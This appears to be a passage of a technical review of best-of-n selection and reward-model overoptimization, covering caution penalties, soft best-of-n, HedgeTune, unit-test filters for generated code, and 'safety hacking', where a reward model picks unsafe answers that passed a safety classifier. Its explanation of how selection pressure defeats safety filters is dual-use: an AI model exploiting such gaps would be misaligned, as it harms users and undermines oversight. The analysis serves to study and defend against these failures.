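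| Selection rule | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, 512 answers | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, 512 answers | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks from other fields.

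Caution removes most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, but in their results accuracy drops 1.5 points after its peak. Their headline gain of 15.5% compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at 512 answers. With 512 answers for both, the gain is 13.4%. On the two harder sets, accuracy was highest when the program picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model.

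Making the penalty network more accurate didn't help. A version with the reward model's full architecture predicted the activations with about half the error, but accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 78 to 80%, compared with 81 to 82% for simpler versions. A network that is too capable also predicts the activations of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. Predicting the activations of a random network instead of the reward model's, a standard technique for detecting novelty in reinforcement learning, gave at most 74.9% accuracy at 512 answers.

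Individual cases suggest what the penalty detects. In one problem, Mandy borrows $100 for three months at 2% a month, and the task is to find how much she must repay. A high-scoring answer explained the interest formula but wrongly converted the three months into a quarter of a year and arrived at $105. It also left out the final line that the prompt required. Another answer gave the correct $106 in the required format but received a low reward. The penalty moved the correct answer above the wrong one. Yu and colleagues note that picking familiar answers removes badly formatted ones, so the penalty partly acts as a format check. A hard filter for the required final line might achieve some of the same gain with almost no computation, but they didn't test this.

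The paper's theory assumes that all features of an answer are normally distributed, and that the reward model is exactly right about the familiar ones and arbitrarily wrong about the others. Under these assumptions, best-of-n achieves a constant fraction of the best quality in the pool, as in the earlier normal model. With caution, the fraction approaches 100% as the pool grows. This explains why caution could beat best-of-n, but it doesn't explain why accuracy falls.

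### Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(κs(y)). Setting κ to zero makes all n answers equally likely, and a very large κ gives ordinary best-of-n. For the five scores used above and κ = 5, the probabilities are 64%, 23%, 9%, 3% and 1%. The method needs no training and no further scoring.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence is at most

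log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−κ))),

for rewards between 0 and 1. As n grows, this approaches κ, so a fixed κ limits the divergence however large the pool is. They find that smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

The bound is loose, and an exact calculation shows that soft selection differs little from drawing fewer answers. The calculation replaces each score with its rank u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. In a very large pool, soft best-of-n with κ = 17 has a KL divergence of log 17 − 1 = 1.83 nats, and its winner has an average rank of 94.1%. Ordinary best-of-16 has almost exactly the same divergence and the same average rank. The program would therefore draw 1,600 answers for about the same selection it could get by drawing 16. With raw scores the match is less exact, because the gaps between scores also matter.

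HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), finds the best n or κ from a sample of answers whose gold reward is known. It converts scores to ranks and estimates g(u), the average gold reward at each rank. The winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), so the slope of its average gold reward as n changes is the average, over winners, of

g(u)·(1/n + log u).

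HedgeTune searches for the n at which this slope is zero. Because log u averages −1/n over winners, as in the derivation of the KL divergence, the slope equals the covariance between gold reward and log u. At the best n this covariance is zero, so a higher rank among winners no longer tends to go with higher gold reward.

Suppose an answer of rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, is correct with probability 0.5 + 0.4u, except in the top 1%, where the reward model overrates bad answers and only 20% are correct. A random answer is then correct 69% of the time. Because of the fault in the top 1%, accuracy peaks at 80% with n = 7, then falls to 77% with n = 16, 45% with n = 100 and 20% with n = 1,600.

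HedgeTune requires collecting gold labels, but it needs nothing extra when users ask questions. Khalaf and colleagues report that it reduced reward hacking in tests on mathematics, reasoning and human preferences. Yu and colleagues consider its improvement over best-of-n limited, probably because best-of-n already keeps KL divergence low unless n is enormous. In their own GSM8K tests, caution maintained its accuracy better than soft best-of-n or the pessimistic sampler, and combining it with either was about as stable as using caution alone. This is plausible because caution changes which answers rank highest, while soft selection and HedgeTune change only how strongly the program favors high-ranking answers.

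Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of answers from a Poisson distribution. A fixed pool with a strict filter does nearly the same thing. If each of 1,600 answers passes the filter with probability p = 1%, the number that pass approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 16.

For a filtered system, HedgeTune would need the ranks and gold rewards of the passing answers, and the n it found would be the best number of passing answers, m. But recognizing that a passing answer is in the top 1% takes at least 100 passing answers to the same problem, or about 10,000 draws when the pass rate, p, is 1%.

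### Reward error among the answers that pass

The guarantees for best-of-n and the pessimistic sampler use ε², an average over all of the language model's answers. A strict filter discards most of the answers that went into this average. Let ε_F² be the average squared error among passing answers. They make up a share p of all answers and so contribute p·ε_F² to the overall average. The failing answers can't contribute less than zero, so p·ε_F² is at most ε², and

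ε_F² ≤ ε²/p.

If ε² is 0.04 and p is 1%, the bound on the survivors' average squared error is 4. Squared error cannot exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The reward model could give every good survivor a 0 and every bad one a 1, and this would add only 0.01 to the overall average squared error. A typical error of 0.2 on ordinary answers therefore guarantees nothing about the error on survivors. The bound becomes informative only when p is larger than ε², which is 4% here. At p = 10%, it limits the survivors' average squared error to 0.4.

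All of this happens before the reward model ranks anything. Picking the best of m survivors can multiply the average squared error by up to m again. Since m/p equals N, the bound on the winner's average error is

√(m·ε²/p) = √(Nε²).

In this theory, the guarantee for the best of 16 survivors is thus the same as for an unfiltered best-of-1,600. If the developer instead measures the reward model's error on answers that pass the filter, the bound is √(m·ε_F²), and only the 16 survivors count.

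The filter also improves coverage, which can make up for the larger error. If every answer that π* would return passes the filter, filtering makes each of these answers 1/p times as probable, and the coverage coefficient falls from C to pC. Suppose 0.5% of the model's answers are correct and a filter passes 1% of all answers, including every correct one. Half of the answers that pass are then correct, and the coefficient falls from 200 to 2.

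The pessimistic sampler's guarantee, √(Cε²), is about 0.28 with ε² = 0.0004 and no filter. If the squared error is the same among answers that pass the filter, the guarantee falls to 0.028. In the worst case, the squared error rises a hundredfold to 0.04 and the guarantee is 0.28 again, no better than without the filter. A filter that also rejects good answers could produce worse results than no filter.

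Better coverage also reduces the number of survivors needed. When half of the survivors are correct, a set of eight includes at least one correct answer 99.6% of the time. Ranking more than eight barely raises that chance, but it adds incorrect answers that the reward model could overrate.

### When the worst case is realistic

The worst case requires the reward model's errors to be concentrated in the 1% of answers that pass. This could happen when the filter accepts only a kind of answer that the language model rarely writes. For example, a tutor might want solutions that use no algebra and at most forty words. If the reward model was trained on long, step-by-step solutions, almost every answer that passes will be unlike its training data.

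Difficult problems can have the same effect without an unusual filter, because they can make the reward model less reliable, as the results on BigBench-Hard suggest. A quota rule also draws its largest pools for these problems.

A filter can instead select answers that the reward model scores accurately. In Mandy's problem, a check for the required final line would have rejected the wrong answer that scored highly. If most overrated answers are long explanations that ignore the format, this check lowers the reward model's error among the answers that pass. It doesn't catch a wrong number on a correctly formatted final line.

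A high ε_F² isn't always harmful either. If the reward model scores every short solution 0.5 too low, the squared error among short solutions is 0.25, but their order is still correct. Aminian and colleagues remove such shifts by converting both proxy and gold rewards to ranks before measuring errors. Their method assumes that gold reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly to answers graded only as right or wrong. For those, a developer can count how often the reward model scores a correct survivor above an incorrect one for the same problem.

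That test is easy to grade because the solutions are known, but generating the answers takes a lot of compute. At p = 1%, it takes about 20,000 draws to get 200 survivors. That many survivors is enough to reveal a reward model that is generally unreliable on passing answers, but not enough to reveal a fault that affects one survivor in a thousand.

Caution would need a similar adjustment. If its penalty network was trained only on ordinary answers, the answers that pass an unusual filter may all be about equally unfamiliar to it. It would then subtract nearly the same penalty from every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Training the network on answers that pass would restore the differences between their penalties, but collecting 5,000 such answers at p = 1% would take about 500,000 draws. The network would also then give the whole group low penalties, even if the reward model was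 never trained on anything like it.

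## Unit tests as the filter for generated code

Code generation routinely uses strict filters over large pools, because a computer can check a program by running it. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected output. Gold reward is whether the program is correct, which researchers usually judge with a larger set of tests that the filter doesn't use.

A test covers only its own input, so a wrong program can pass, which is called a false pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The task is to return the positive numbers in a list, and one model's program also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed a longer set that included decimals.

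### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that enters programming competitions. Each problem comes with one or two examples of an input and its correct output, and the organisers judge submissions with hidden tests. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++, and ran them on the examples. On average, 0.73% of the programs from its largest model passed, which still left thousands out of a million. On 8% of the problems, none of the million programs passed.

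The experiment allowed ten submissions per problem. AlphaCode chose them by running the surviving programs on extra test inputs generated by a second model and grouping the programs that produced identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, without using a learned model to score the programs. The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, but correct programs agree with each other, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

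| How AlphaCode chose ten survivors | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws | 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| One from each of the largest groups | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The figures are percentages of 117 validation problems for which at least one submission passed the hidden tests.

The improvement in the first row comes from problems where the smaller pool contained few passing programs or none. A random survivor from a million draws is no more likely to be correct than one from a thousand draws on the same problem, so once a problem has ten survivors, further draws don't improve a random choice among them. Without the filter, the solve rate stayed flat as the number of draws grew.

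AlphaCode 2 added a learned scorer. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the system sampled up to a million C++ programs per problem, and the example tests removed about 95% of them, leaving 50,000 on average. It grouped the rest as before and kept the ten largest groups. A fine-tuned Gemini Pro model then estimated how likely each program was to be correct, and the system submitted the highest-scoring program from each group. It solved 43% of 77 recent competition problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode.

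The solve rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of draws, up to a million draws. This is encouraging for filtered selection, but it is weak evidence about the scorer, which had few opportunities to make the results worse. Programs in the same group had behaved identically on the invented inputs, so in most cases they were probably all correct or all wrong, and group size determined which ten competed. A reward model that ranks all 50,000 survivors and returns one program would be under far more optimization pressure.

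### Correct programs among the survivors

Suppose a share c of the model's programs is correct. Let t be the chance that a correct program passes the filter and f the chance that a wrong one does. The acceptance probability is then

p = ct + (1 − c)f,

and Bayes' rule gives the share of survivors that are correct, or the purity of the survivors:

ct / (ct + (1 − c)f).

If 1% of programs are correct and always pass, and wrong programs pass 2% of the time, then the overall pass rate p is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98%. Correct programs make up 0.01/0.0298, or 34%, of the survivors, and getting 16 survivors takes about 540 draws on average. A filter that passes only 0.2% of wrong programs lowers p to 1.2%. Getting 16 survivors then takes about 1,340 draws, but 83% of them are correct.

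A filter can also become stricter by rejecting correct programs. For example, an overloaded test server might time out at random and reject 60% of the programs that would have passed. This also raises the number of draws to about 1,340, but purity stays at 34%. A time limit that is too short for most correct programs could lower purity.

| Filter | Correct programs that pass (t) | Wrong programs that pass (f) | Draws for 16 survivors | Correct survivors |
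|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 2% | 540 | 34% |
| With better tests | 100% | 0.2% | 1,340 | 83% |
| With random time-outs | 40% | 0.8% | 1,340 | 34% |
| With a very short time limit | 20% | 1% | 1,340 | 17% |

The last three filters need pools of the same size, so the pool size can't tell a designer which of them is in use. The purity depends on the ratio t/f. In terms of odds, the rule is

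odds after the filter = odds before the filter × t/f.

The odds before the filter are 1 to 99 in every row. Filtering multiplies them by t/f, which is 50 for the original filter and 500 for the better tests. Random time-outs reduce t and f by the same factor, so t/f stays at 50. The short time limit reduces it to 20.

To estimate t, a designer needs a few programs known to be correct, such as human solutions to old problems. Estimating f requires a sample of the model's own wrong programs, because wrong programs written by people may fail in different ways.

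A pool can also grow because the problem is harder. If only one program in 10,000 is correct, the filter with better tests needs about 7,600 draws to fill a quota of 16 survivors, and fewer than 5% of the survivors are correct. A larger pool may therefore accompany a higher share of correct survivors when it results from a better filter, but it accompanies a lower share when the filter is the same and the problem is harder.

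Li and colleagues measured the effect of better tests while preparing the hidden tests for their experiments. They took 50 problems that a smaller model appeared to have solved and read one passing program for each. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of these programs were wrong. They then generated more tests, raising the average to about 204 per problem, and dropped problems whose tests were still inadequate. The share of wrong programs fell to 4%, although another 42% were too slow to count as proper solutions. For HumanEval, with about 8 tests per problem, 30% of the passing programs were wrong.

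### The ceiling on resampling

The simplest way to use a filter is resampling, which draws programs until one passes and returns it. The returned program is a random draw from the programs that pass, so its chance of being correct equals the purity. In the first example above, this chance is 34% whether the budget is a thousand draws or a billion. A larger budget only makes it more likely that the system returns a program at all.

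Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of basic Python tasks, using each benchmark's original tests as the filter. To detect false passes, they ran the passing programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks, and counted a program as correct if it passed them all. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. They excluded tasks on which some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones, so correct programs in their experiment effectively always pass the filter.

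Among programs that passed the unit tests, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. For some models, even programs that passed were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, so no amount of resampling would allow such a model to match GPT-4o. The difference came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analysed, over 10% of passing programs were wrong.

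Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Bayes' rule offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. If correct programs always pass and wrong ones pass 25% of the time for every model, then 96% of passing programs are correct for a model that is right 87% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that is right 13% of the time. The weaker model's wrong programs are no more likely to pass in this example, but it writes more of them for each correct program.

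### Why fewer than ten attempts can be best

The ceiling alone gives no reason to stop early, because another attempt can still solve a problem that every earlier attempt failed. Stroebl and colleagues found a reason to stop when they penalized false passes. A correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and returning nothing scored 0. Computation carried no penalty. They shuffled the 200 programs for each HumanEval task 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit on the number of attempts.

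When the penalty for a false pass was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning the model shouldn't have attempted the tasks. Results varied more at lower penalties. The Code Llama and Command models often did best with many more attempts than Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers found no clear explanation.

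Later attempts are riskier because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks usually get a passing program at once, so the tasks left after several failures are mostly hard ones, where passing programs are less often correct. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and Llama solves them 87% of the time, compared with 13% for hard tasks. Correct programs always pass, and wrong ones pass 25% of the time. These values give the following results.

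| Attempt | Tasks on which it returns a correct program | Tasks on which it returns a false pass | Highest cost at which it is worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

The last column is the ratio of the second to the third. If the penalty for a false pass is 4 points, only the first attempt is worthwhile. If the penalty is half a point, every further attempt is worthwhile, because the ratio doesn't fall below 0.6 even on hard tasks. With unlimited attempts, the model ends up with a correct program on 72% of tasks and a false pass on the other 28%.

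The low limits therefore depend on the assumptions that a wrong program does more harm than no program, and that the system can tell a hard task from an easy one only by its own failures. The share of tasks solved correctly keeps rising with every attempt, but the score falls because it also subtracts points for the growing number of false passes. This isn't overoptimization, because no reward model is choosing among the programs that pass the tests.

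The quota rule makes this worse because it keeps drawing programs for the hardest problems until enough of them pass. A limit on the number of draws lets the system return nothing on those problems instead. How low to set the limit depends on how much harm a false pass would do, which is a lot for code that handles passwords and little for a script that someone will check by hand.

### Ranking the programs that pass

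Filtered best-of-n can do better than picking a survivor at random if the reward model tends to score correct programs higher. In the first example, increasing N from 540 to 5,400 raises the number of survivors from 16 to 160, and 34% of them are still correct on average. Suppose scores are normally distributed and correct survivors score one standard deviation higher on average than false passes. The top-scoring program is then correct 74% of the time with 16 survivors and 89% of the time with 160, so the ceiling on resampling doesn't apply. However, a reward model that favours false passes would push accuracy below 34%.

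To tell correct programs from false passes, the reward model needs information that the tests didn't use, and code style may provide some. When Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules for variable names, comments and line length, false passes broke the rules more often than correct programs did. The researchers didn't test whether a reward model could use this difference.

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter followed by a reward model on CodeContests, a set of competition problems released by Li and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 programs per problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model had learned from pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. The table shows how often the program chosen from a pool of 64 candidates was correct.

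| Filter | Most common program | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| First test | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| First ten tests | 17.1% | 18.1% |

Running the full test suite on every program gave 20.7%, which is roughly the share of problems with a correct program in the pool. With ten tests as the filter, the system therefore found a correct program for about 87% of the problems that had one, compared with 31% for the reward model alone. Most of this improvement came from the filter, since replacing a simple vote with the reward model after filtering added only one percentage point. On HumanEval, the vote scored higher than the reward model, 92.5% to 90.1%.

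The researchers didn't retrain the reward model for filtered programs, so the filter can only have helped by removing wrong programs that the reward model had ranked above a correct one. Many of these had small bugs that barely changed how the code looked. In Python, for instance, `/` divides exactly and `//` rounds down. Programs that used the wrong one made up 2.9% of the candidates and 3.4% of the reward model's top 16, so ranking didn't remove them, but one test can expose the error. The tests and the reward model made different mistakes, which is the favourable case in the earlier normal model.

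Orlanski and colleagues also report that the programs removed by tests ranked 65th out of 128 on average, much better than the average of 97th for programs removed by a syntax check. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten-test filter removed 90 to 97% of the CodeContests programs, and a group that large must have an average rank near the middle. Even if the reward model had ranked every removed program at the bottom, the average would have been at most about 71.

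Usually only about two to six programs in a pool of 64 passed the tests, so the reward model had few to rank. The experiment therefore shows that tests can correct a reward model, but it doesn't show what happens when the model ranks hundreds of passing programs.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) tests a related system over a range of pool sizes, using agents that repair bugs in real software projects from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Choosing among an agent's attempts by test results alone or by a learned score alone levelled off at about 43% of bugs fixed. Using the learned score to choose between attempts with equal test results raised this to 51% with 26 attempts. The tests often couldn't distinguish between attempts, and the agent's written reasoning could skew the learned score, so each method made up for some of the other's weaknesses.

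The scorer also affects how soon the improvement stops. *SWE-World* (2026) compares three learned scorers on up to eight attempts per bug, without running any tests. The success rate rose steadily from 55.0% to 68.2% with a scorer that first predicts a detailed test report. It levelled off after about five attempts with the scorer from *R2E-Gym* and fluctuated with the third scorer, ending below 60% in both cases.

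*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) measured the effect of much larger pools than these. Its system, GenCluster, sampled up to 5,000 programs for each part of a problem from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The filter removed only programs that failed to compile or gave no output on a generated input. GenCluster grouped the rest by behaviour, and a language model ranked the groups by comparing pairs of programs, one from each group. The system could submit up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants.

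GenCluster's score rose from 332 out of a possible 600 points with 50 draws to 447 with 5,000, enough for a gold medal. Submitting programs at random from the 5,000 scored only 300, so most of the benefit of the large pool depended on the selection. The score with perfect selection rose faster than GenCluster's, which means the system missed more of the correct programs it had generated as the pool grew. But its own score was still rising at 5,000 draws, so this was not yet overoptimization.

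## A safety classifier followed by a reward model

In the coding experiments, few programs usually reached the reward model, so it could select from only a few that the tests had wrongly passed. A safety classifier, by contrast, evaluates answers without running anything and often passes most of them, so the reward model receives a long list that includes any unsafe answers the classifier missed. In August 2026, Wachi and colleagues examined how often the final answer is one of these.

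### Safety hacking

The procedure is filtered best-of-n with a classifier as the filter. The classifier scores each answer's safety between 0 and 1, and an answer passes if it scores at least b. If none passes, the program returns nothing.

Suppose a pharmacy uses such a program to answer questions about painkillers. One draft in a thousand gives a daily dose that is too high, in the same calm wording as the correct drafts, and the classifier passes it. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident, specific advice, that draft may outscore all the correct ones and be returned. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the learned filter but violates the true safety standard, so returning nothing doesn't count. The term describes an outcome and doesn't imply that either model is trying to get around the filter.

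The failure has two stages, contamination and amplification. Contamination means that some of the answers that survive the classifier are unsafe. If δ is the unsafe share of the survivors (one minus their purity, in the terms used for unit tests), picking a survivor at random would return an unsafe answer with probability δ. Amplification means that ranking the survivors raises this probability. If 2.5% of survivors are unsafe but the top-scoring survivor is unsafe 7% of the time, ranking has nearly tripled the risk. If the reward model scores unsafe answers low, ranking reduces the risk instead.

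### The top of the two score distributions

Amplification depends on whether safe or unsafe answers get the highest scores among those that pass the filter. For any reward level t, let A(t) be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the chance that it is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. Wachi and colleagues call these joint tails, because each combines how often the language model produces that kind of answer with how highly the reward model scores it.

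The program is certain to return an unsafe answer if at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe survivor does. The chance that no safe survivor in the pool scores above t is (1 − A(t))^N. Subtracting the pools in which no survivor of either kind scores above t gives a lower bound:

P(unsafe) ≥ (1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N.

The same argument with the groups exchanged gives an upper bound. The program is certain to return a safe answer if at least one safe survivor scores above some level s and no unsafe survivor does, so

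P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − (1 − B(s))^N + (1 − A(s) − B(s))^N.

Both bounds hold for every choice of t and s, so a designer can search for the levels that make them tightest. In practice, it is enough to count the safe and unsafe survivors above some level. If a pool contains on average at most 0.1 safe survivors and at least 3 unsafe ones above that level, the chance of an unsafe selection is at least 86%. If it contains at least 3 safe survivors and at most 0.1 unsafe ones on average, the chance is at most 15%.

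The limit theorem gives a condition under which the chance of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 1 as the pool grows. The level t must be able to rise with N so that the expected number of safe survivors above it, N·A(t), goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe survivors above it, N·B(t), grows without limit. If this condition holds for only a tenth of prompts, for example, the overall rate of unsafe selections eventually reaches at least about a tenth.

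Wachi and colleagues prove that this happens even when the errors in both groups have normal-like rather than heavy tails, provided that the reward model's errors spread more widely on unsafe survivors than on safe ones and true rewards stay within a finite range. If the errors have standard deviations of 0.2 for safe survivors and 1 for unsafe ones, and the level rises as √(log N), then, ignoring slower-changing factors, the expected number of safe survivors above the level shrinks like N^−11.5, while the number of unsafe ones grows like √N. These exponents don't depend on the share of unsafe answers, so a filter that admits fewer of them delays the failure to a larger pool but prevents it only if it admits none.

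### A rare false pass

A two-answer example shows that good average accuracy gives no protection. A language model produces a safe answer with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. Both answers have a true reward of 0. The classifier scores the safe answer 1 and the unsafe answer b, which is just enough to pass. The reward model correctly scores the safe answer 0 but gives the unsafe answer a small positive score ξ.

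Because ξ is above zero, the program returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears in the pool at all. All N draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N, so

P(unsafe) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≥ 1 − e^(−Nε),

where the inequality follows from 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε). The chance is at least 63% when N is 1/ε, 95% when it is 3/ε, and 99% when it is 5/ε.

The classifier is wrong by b on a share ε of answers and exact on the rest, so its root-mean-square error is b√ε, and the reward model's is ξ√ε. With ε = 0.001, b = 0.95 and ξ = 1, both errors are about 0.03, yet filtered best-of-n selects an unsafe answer from a pool of 1,600 80% of the time. As ε shrinks, both errors go to zero, but a pool of a few times 1/ε answers still makes an unsafe selection nearly certain.

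Every answer passes in this example, so the reward model ranks all 1,600. The running example has only 16 survivors, but that doesn't lower the risk if false passes are equally common among the draws. At one unsafe pass per thousand draws, a pool of 1,600 still contains an average of 1.6, which is a tenth of the 16 survivors, and the chance that at least one is present is still 80%. The risk depends on the expected number of unsafe survivors, which is Nε or, equivalently, mδ.

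### The toy problem

Wachi and colleagues simulated a less extreme case. Of the answers drawn, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Unsafe answers make up 2.5% of those that pass. Among the answers that pass, the true reward is 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The reward model adds normally distributed noise to the true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1 for unsafe ones.

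In the simulation, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe with one draw. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.786 to 0.200. When the answer was instead chosen at random from those that passed the classifier, the unsafe rate stayed near 2.3% at every pool size.

In the largest pool, about 3,200 safe candidates pass the classifier, and their highest score averages 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.6 ≈ 1.5. About 82 unsafe candidates also pass, and their highest score averages 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6. The unsafe group has the higher top score, even though the safe group is 39 times as large, because the reward model's errors vary more on unsafe candidates.

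Control runs confirmed that pool size alone doesn't cause the failure. When the noise was equally small in both groups, the share of unsafe selections fell to zero by 32 draws. At 8,192 draws, the share was still zero when the unsafe group's noise level was 0.2, but it reached 70% when the level was 0.6. Runs without false passes necessarily showed no safety hacking.

### What a stricter filter changes

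The toy filter passes 40% of answers, compared with 1% in the running example. The next table keeps the toy problem's rewards and noise but starts from 1,600 draws. The quota rule passes exactly 16 of them, each with a 2.5% chance of being unsafe. The table's figures are original calculations, not results from the paper.

| Filter and average number of draws | Survivors | Unsafe share of survivors (δ) | Chance of an unsafe selection |
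|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, 1,600 draws | 16 | 2.5% | 7% |
| Original filter, 16,000 draws | 160 | 2.5% | 40% |
| Ten times as strict on safe and unsafe answers alike, 16,000 draws | 16 | 2.5% | 7% |
| Ten times as strict overall, but rejects no more unsafe answers, 16,000 draws | 16 | 25% | 52% |
| Ten times as strict overall, passes a hundredth as many unsafe answers, 16,000 draws | 16 | 0.25% | 0.7% |

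The last four rows use the same pool size, yet the risk ranges from under 1% to over 50%. A larger pool is harmless when it only replaces answers that a stricter filter removed and the answers that pass the filter are as safe as before. It is dangerous when it gives the reward model more answers to rank, or when the stricter filter discards safe answers and keeps the unsafe ones.

A developer who knows only the classifier's average accuracy can't rule out the 52% case. Let γ be the classifier's root-mean-square error over all draws, with true safety counted as 1 or 0. An unsafe answer that passes has a score of at least b where the truth is 0, so its squared error is at least b². Such answers can therefore make up at most γ²/b² of the draws. Dividing by the acceptance probability gives Wachi and colleagues' bound on contamination:

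δ ≤ γ²/(b²p).

With γ = 0.05 and b = 0.95, at most 0.33% of the survivors are unsafe if 83% of answers pass. The limit rises to 28% if 1% pass, and if 0.1% pass it exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. The expected number of unsafe survivors, mδ, is at most Nγ²/b². Like the bound on the reward model's error in the section on mathematics problems, this limit depends on the size of the full pool, not on the 16 survivors.

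The bound describes the worst case. A stricter threshold usually removes unsafe answers faster than safe ones, because otherwise the classifier's scores would be uninformative in that range. But a designer has to measure whether it still does so among the last 1% of answers.

### Two reward models on the same survivors

The language-model experiment used harmful requests from three public test collections, 714 for testing and 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each. The filter was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, with a threshold of 0.95. The ground truth for safety came from a separate classifier released with the HarmBench collection. Wachi and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random orderings of each pool and counted only cases where the program returned an answer.

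Two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, separately ranked the answers that passed the filter. The answers, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels were the same for both, so only the ranking could cause a difference. With one draw there is nothing to rank, and 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256 draws, the rate rose to 13.4% under Beaver and fell to 6.8% under Skywork.

The selected response is unsafe if every candidate that passes the classifier is unsafe, or if both safe and unsafe candidates pass and the reward model scores an unsafe one highest. The reward model can affect whether the selection is safe only when both kinds pass.

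| Filter and reward model | Unsafe with 1 draw | Unsafe with 256 draws | Of which no safe survivor | Of which unsafe beat safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Some parts differ from the totals by 0.1 because of rounding. One benefit of a larger pool is that it usually contains at least one safe survivor. This benefit outweighed the unsafe wins under Skywork but not under Beaver. As the theory predicts, unsafe survivors had more scores at the upper end of Beaver's range, while safe survivors' scores extended further up Skywork's range.

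Beaver's training is a likely explanation, although the experiment doesn't test it. Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project, which trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and intended them to be used together. An answer that complies with a harmful request can look more helpful than a refusal, so a helpfulness score used alone would tend to favour harmful answers that the filter missed.

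As the candidate pool grew, Beaver's proxy reward rose while a measure of true reward fell. GPT-5 mini provided that measure by rating answers from 0 to 1, with 0 for anything unsafe or useless. This is overoptimization as defined at the start, and it occurred among answers that had passed an apparently effective filter.

The last row of the table comes from a repeat with ShieldGemma, a smaller classifier with 2 billion parameters. The unsafe rate rose by under three percentage points, which is small compared with the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, and Wachi and colleagues treat the rise only as consistent with the main result. The rate also excludes prompts for which no answer passed the classifier, which were 14% of prompts with one draw and 1% with 256. Across all prompts, the share that ended in an unsafe answer rose from about 10% to 15%.

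When a ShieldGemma pool contained both safe and unsafe survivors, an unsafe one won 35% of the time. Dividing the 13.8% unsafe-win rate by 35% gives the share of pools with both kinds, about 39%. Including pools with only unsafe survivors, about 40% contained at least one unsafe survivor. With 256 draws, even a reward model that always preferred unsafe answers could not have pushed the unsafe-win rate above that share. Larger pools would raise this ceiling because rarer false passes would appear.

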